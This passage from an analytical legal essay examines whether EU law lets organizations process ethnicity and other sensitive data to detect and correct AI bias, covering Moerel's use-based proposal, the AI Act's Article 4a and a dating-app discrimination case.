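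An employer might meet these conditions if it moved women up the list for technical jobs where they face a proven disadvantage. Moerel's own example would be harder to defend because men are the under-represented group in Dutch primary schools, and the exception does not mention men. LinkedIn's method is also a poor fit because it applies the same formula to every search, regardless of whether a group is at a disadvantage in that occupation.

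### Objections to collecting the data

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius set out arguments for and against letting organizations use sensitive data to combat discrimination by AI. One objection is that storing such data interferes with privacy even if nobody misuses it. The European Court of Human Rights has taken this view of data about people's private lives, but a government can justify the interference if it is necessary and proportionate.

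Moerel's point that recruiters can already see an applicant's ethnic background is a good answer to the claim that an empty database protects applicants from a prejudiced recruiter. The objection about storage still stands, because stored records can be searched and stolen in bulk, while a recruiter's impression of a face cannot. Recruiters also usually cannot see an applicant's religion or sexual orientation, or many disabilities, so collecting data on those traits would give the organization information it did not have.

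Leaks and reuse for other purposes are more practical worries. Some professionals Weerts interviewed wanted to test for bias but hesitated to collect sensitive data because of these risks. Osoba and colleagues add that such harms grow as an organization collects more data and keeps it longer, and that they fall hardest on the people the test is meant to protect.

Moerel argues that legal protection should depend on whether the *use* of data is sensitive, not on whether the data are. She considers using race to prevent discrimination a non-sensitive use, provided that strict technical and organizational measures rule out other purposes. LinkedIn's system shows that such measures are possible, and the AI Act also attaches safeguards to its exception for correcting bias. These measures reasonably address the risk of reuse, as long as somebody checks that organizations comply. They can also make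 leaks less likely and less harmful, but limits on how an organization may use the data do not bind someone who steals them.

An organization could also use fighting discrimination as a pretext for collecting data it wants for something else. Moerel's focus on use makes this objection stronger, because the organization itself states what the use will be. An advertiser that wanted to know its customers' religion could claim to need the data for a fairness audit. Limits on reuse help only if a regulator can find out how the data is used. Letting an outside body hold the data would be a better safeguard, because the organization would then gain nothing by lying about its purpose.

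The last objection is that the methods are not ready, so people would give up privacy for an uncertain benefit. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius call the available measures "immature" in *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* (2025), their slides for a legal training event. Moerel does not address this in the op-ed, which presents adversarial training as a working solution. Weerts's criticism of debiasing strengthens the objection. The objection applies much less to testing, because comparing selection rates is simple arithmetic and the DUO figures were clearly useful.

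### The dispute over ethnic registration

Moerel also applies her argument to Dutch crime policy, where "ethnic registration" is taboo because people fear political abuse. She sides with Dutch scientists who say that reducing inequality requires mapping it first. Their example is a government agency that offers young offenders an alternative punishment so that they avoid a criminal record. Young people of Moroccan origin rarely show up there. To take part, they must admit guilt and show remorse, which Moerel says is difficult because of a culture of shame in Moroccan society. She asks how anyone can improve the situation without knowing that these young people stay away.

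The example is a good argument for measuring, because the government should know if one group keeps getting criminal records that others avoid. But it needs only a statistic about the group, which CBS could probably produce from birthplace data, as it did for DUO, without the agency recording anyone's ethnicity.

The statistic does not support the explanation about shame either, because the same figures would appear if the police referred these young people to the scheme less often, or if their lawyers more often advised them not to confess. A government that accepted the cultural explanation might try to change the families and overlook a problem with the police.

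Moerel says that the benefits of mapping such patterns outweigh the potential for political abuse, but she does not explain how she weighed them. The DUO figures show that the risk is real, because a politician could quote the 86.3% as proof that students from migrant families commit most of the fraud and leave out that staff had selected those students 6.2 times as often. Publishing the selection figures alongside the results would partly remedy this, but that requires collecting data on origin for both.

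## How does Moerel want the law changed, and how far has EU law moved?

In the 2018 op-ed, Moerel argued that protection should depend on how an organization uses data. That idea comes from a larger proposal she had worked out two years earlier with Corien Prins, also at Tilburg. In *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis*, Moerel and Prins (2016) want a single test of whether a company has a legitimate interest in what it is doing with personal data. The test would cover all personal data that companies handle, and a company would apply it when collecting, using, reusing and destroying the data.

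Under Moerel's proposal, purpose limitation and consent would lose their independent role in EU data protection law. Purpose limitation ties the use of data to the purpose for which an organization collected it. Consent would no longer justify processing by itself. In *Purpose or Interest*, Moerel illustrates the idea with a phone app that tracks people's movements and calls to predict whether they will catch flu. People would probably feel differently about the app if the World Health Organization used it during a pandemic. The purpose is the same in both cases, so Moerel concludes that what matters is whose interests the data serves.

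### Sensitive uses instead of sensitive data

Moerel applied this reasoning to the special categories in a 2016 article for IAPP, *GDPR conundrums*, arguing that a fixed list of sensitive data covers both too little and too much. The list omits purchase records, although the data broker Acxiom can reportedly tell from them who is predisposed to diabetes. It also omits passwords and credit card details. Pension records, on the other hand, include the name and gender of an employee's partner and so reveal the employee's sexual orientation, even if the pension fund only wants to know whom to pay.

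The diabetes example is weaker than the pension example. Once Acxiom labels someone as a likely diabetic, the label is arguably health data, so Article 9 would cover it even if it does not cover the purchases. The pension example is closer to a bias test, because both involve an organization that holds data on a sensitive trait without using it against anyone.

Moerel also objects that the exceptions in Article 9 do not require anyone to weigh the interests in the individual case, on the assumption that legislators did this when they wrote the exceptions. A company with valid consent could therefore process sensitive data in a way that would fail a legitimate interest test, which is why Moerel says the test can protect people better. In her 2020 article *EU Data Protection Laws Are Not Fit For Purpose*, republished on Morrison Foerster's website, she adds that people often click "OK" just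 to access a service. The EU's privacy regulators had already tried to apply the legitimate interest test on top of the rules for sensitive data. Moerel asks why the ordinary rules should not apply in the first place.

Moerel thinks the GDPR already introduces her test, the legitimate interest test, "through the back door". Before an organization processes sensitive data on a large scale, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment, which examines whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, what risks it creates and how to limit them. Moerel says this amounts to the same test.

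The comparison is fair, but the assessment applies in addition to Article 9. Even with an excellent assessment, an employer may not record its applicants' ethnicity unless it has an Article 9 exception. The employer could rely on the weighing alone only if Article 9's separate regime were abolished, as Moerel proposes.

### Who weighs the interests first?

Under Moerel's test, an employer that suspects that its hiring tool discriminates would have a good case. It has a legal duty not to discriminate, and it can limit the effect on applicants by restricting access to the data and deleting it after checking the tool. But an advertiser that wanted to know its customers' religion would also apply the test itself. The main argument against the proposal is that the organization that wants the data first judges whether it may have it, while other people bear most of the harm if it is wrong.

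Moerel accepts this order of events. She describes the GDPR as a system in which companies answer for their conduct afterwards, and she warns that regulators could not review endless notifications in advance. Regulators' limited capacity is a real constraint, but a regulator who disagrees with a company two years later cannot undo a leak. A ban is also easier to enforce than an open test. An inspector who finds a religion column in a customer database can ask which exception applies, without having to redo the company's weighing.

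Moerel and Prins do propose stronger enforcement, and consent has a similar weakness, since the organization that wants the data writes the consent form. The argument is still a good one against abolishing Article 9 altogether, but it is weaker against allowing bias tests. The legislature can weigh the interests for that one use and set the conditions in advance, as the EU did in the AI Act.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

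The AI Act of 2024 kept the ban on processing sensitive data but added an exception in Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk AI systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those for employment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. In IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that the exception did not seem to cover an organization that only rents a finished system.

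Article 10(5) probably never took effect. The core duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July and replaced Article 10(5) with a wider exception, Article 4a.

The new exception covers both providers and deployers. As the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines them, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Article 4a has separate rules for two groups:

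- Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data to the extent strictly necessary for the bias detection and correction that the Act requires of them.
- Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, may do so where it is strictly necessary to deal with certain biases. These are biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The text singles out systems whose outputs influence later inputs, as when police use risk scores to decide whom to search. This rule creates no duty to test.

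Both groups must meet the same six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data, and the organization applies state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organization controls and documents that access.
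4. The organization does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or give them access in any other way.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The exception already applies because legislators wanted providers to be able to prepare before the duties for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and credit start on 2 December 2027. In the regulation's preamble, the European Union describes bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest, which links Article 4a to the exception in Article 9 of the GDPR. The rest of the GDPR still applies, so an organization that tests for bias on a large scale must both meet the legislature's conditions and carry out the impact assessment that Moerel regards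 as her own test.

The first condition would probably have stopped DUO from keeping its own records of students' origin, because anonymous counts from Statistics Netherlands were enough to reveal the disparity. A private employer cannot request such counts, so it has a stronger case for needing its own data.

The ban on sharing keeps organizations from trading in the data, but it may also hinder outside testing. A company that sells hiring software usually has no contact with applicants, and the employer is not allowed to tell the company their ethnicity. The text does not specify whether "other parties" includes an auditor who works on the employer's instructions. If so, the exception rules out having someone other than the employer hold the data, which is one of the better safeguards against misuse.

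An organization can easily delete the data after a test or a round of training, but deletion is difficult to reconcile with adjusting every ranking, as LinkedIn does for gender. Balancing rankings by ethnicity in this way would require holding the data indefinitely, and it is hard to see how that could count as exceptional use.

### Reactions to Article 4a

The European Commission had proposed a looser version in November 2025. It required processing to be "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' use of data, supported the wider exception in principle. They reasoned that no list of high-risk systems can be complete and that uncorrected bias may harm more people than testing for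 it. But they wanted to require strict necessity for everyone, add examples to the preamble and limit the exception to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious".

The final text requires strict necessity throughout, and the preamble gives one example, tools that score applications for public permits or licences. The text sets no separate threshold for how serious a bias must be. A bias that is likely to lead to prohibited discrimination qualifies even if it harms few people, although a small effect would make it harder to show that processing sensitive data is strictly necessary.

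European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organizations, opposed the amendment together with groups such as Amnesty International. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the exception could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It also warns that AI tools can increasingly re-identify people in pseudonymised data, and that regulators will find misuse harder to detect in systems that are not high-risk, because most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply to those systems.

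The point about pseudonymisation is sound, but pseudonymisation is only one of the safeguards, and deletion limits how long anyone could exploit its weakness. The oversight problem is more serious. The EDPB and EDPS stress that data protection authorities have primary responsibility for supervising this processing, but the authorities may not know it is happening, because Article 4a requires an organization to record its reasons but does not require it to send them to anyone.

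The GDPR requires an organization to consult its regulator in advance if the impact assessment shows a high risk "in the absence of" measures to reduce it. In 2016 Moerel pointed out that this wording could cover every project that would be risky without safeguards, or only those that remain risky with them. She prefers the second reading, under which an organization that considers its own safeguards good enough could start without telling the regulator.

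### A recruiter, a mortgage lender and a dating app

The table shows whether three organizations could use data on ethnicity to test their systems. Every "yes" applies only if the use is strictly necessary and the organization meets all the conditions.

| Organization | Article 9 alone | Article 10(5), had it applied | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | No practical exception | Only as provider of the tool | Yes, as provider or deployer |
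| Mortgage lender | No, because consent is rarely free | Only as provider of the tool | Yes, as provider or deployer |
| Breeze, a dating app | Only with consent, probably from a skewed sample | No, because dating apps are not high-risk | Yes |

The big change for the recruiter is that Article 4a lets an employer test a hiring tool for bias even if another company built it. Under Article 10(5), the software company could have run that test, but the employer renting the tool could not, even though the employer was the one dealing with applicants. Article 4a does not oblige applicants to answer, however, and those who fear discrimination may leave the question about ethnicity blank. The employer could presumably use the same exception to estimate ethnicity from surnames, though some estimates would be wrong.

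The mortgage lender is in much the same position, and according to IAPP's article, consent from loan applicants is generally invalid. With data on ethnicity, the lender can compare rejection rates across groups, but it still cannot tell how many rejected applicants would have repaid the loan. DUO had the same gap with students nobody checked.

The law has changed most for the dating app Breeze. *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024) analyses its case in detail. Breeze shows each user only a few profiles a day and prompts two users to arrange a date if they like each other. Users complained in a survey that they saw too little ethnic diversity, and Breeze began to suspect its own algorithm. It asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it was allowed to intervene.

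The algorithm had no data on ethnicity, and Breeze kept users' photos separate from it. It learned from profile texts and from whom people liked, and it favoured profiles with a high "match percentage", the estimated chance that both people would like each other. Suppose a white user likes 20% of white people's profiles and 15% of other people's, and 20% of the people in either group would like this user back. The match percentages are then 4% and 3%. The difference is small, but an algorithm that always filled the few daily places with the highest percentages would show this user only white people as long as there were enough of them. (These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Breeze knows how strongly the algorithm favours high percentages.)

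In September 2023 the Institute concluded that the algorithm discriminated indirectly against non-white users. It accepted Breeze's assumptions that most users were white and that people often prefer to date within their own ethnic group, although neither party cited research for them. It did not measure the discrimination. Breeze offered no objective justification, so the Institute did not examine whether one existed. The Institute's decisions are advisory, but it told Breeze that the company was both allowed and required to prevent the discriminatory effect.

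So an equality body can find discrimination without data on ethnicity, at least when the company itself raises the suspicion. Correcting the algorithm without such data is harder. Breeze could guarantee every profile a minimum number of views without knowing anyone's ethnicity, and if that were enough to correct the bias, sensitive data would not be strictly necessary. But Breeze would need to know who belongs to which ethnic group to check whether it was enough.

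Article 4a now gives Breeze a legal way to obtain that information, and the Institute's decision would help show that the bias is likely to lead to prohibited discrimination. Accurate data would still be difficult to get, because many users might not answer and guessing from their photos is legally risky. The AI Act prohibits systems that infer a person's race from biometric data. It makes an exception for labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets, but it is unclear whether that exception covers a dating app.

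Breeze also asked whether it could improve the chances of non-white users. The Institute answered that measures to prevent the discrimination do not count as positive action, because they give these users a more equal position rather than a privileged one. The Institute is generally stricter about algorithms that use gender as a variable, so Breeze would be safer using ethnicity to test or retrain its algorithm than feeding in each user's ethnicity whenever the algorithm selects profiles.

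### The pending amendment of the GDPR

A separate proposal, also from November 2025, would amend the GDPR. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* describes two new exceptions to Article 9, one for verifying people's identity with biometric data and one for AI. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package*, the AI exception would let organizations process sensitive data when necessary to develop or operate an AI system or model, subject to safeguards. Unlike Article 4a, this exception is not limited to correcting bias.

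The EU has not adopted the proposal. Its member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. On 17 November the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as plans, as its topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* shows.

Moerel wants the special categories abolished, which the proposal would not do even if the EU adopts it. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that the Commission had considered changing how the GDPR treats sensitive data but dropped the change before publication, and that the European Data Protection Board's chair was relieved. Moerel does not appear to have commented publicly on Article 10(5) or Article 4a.
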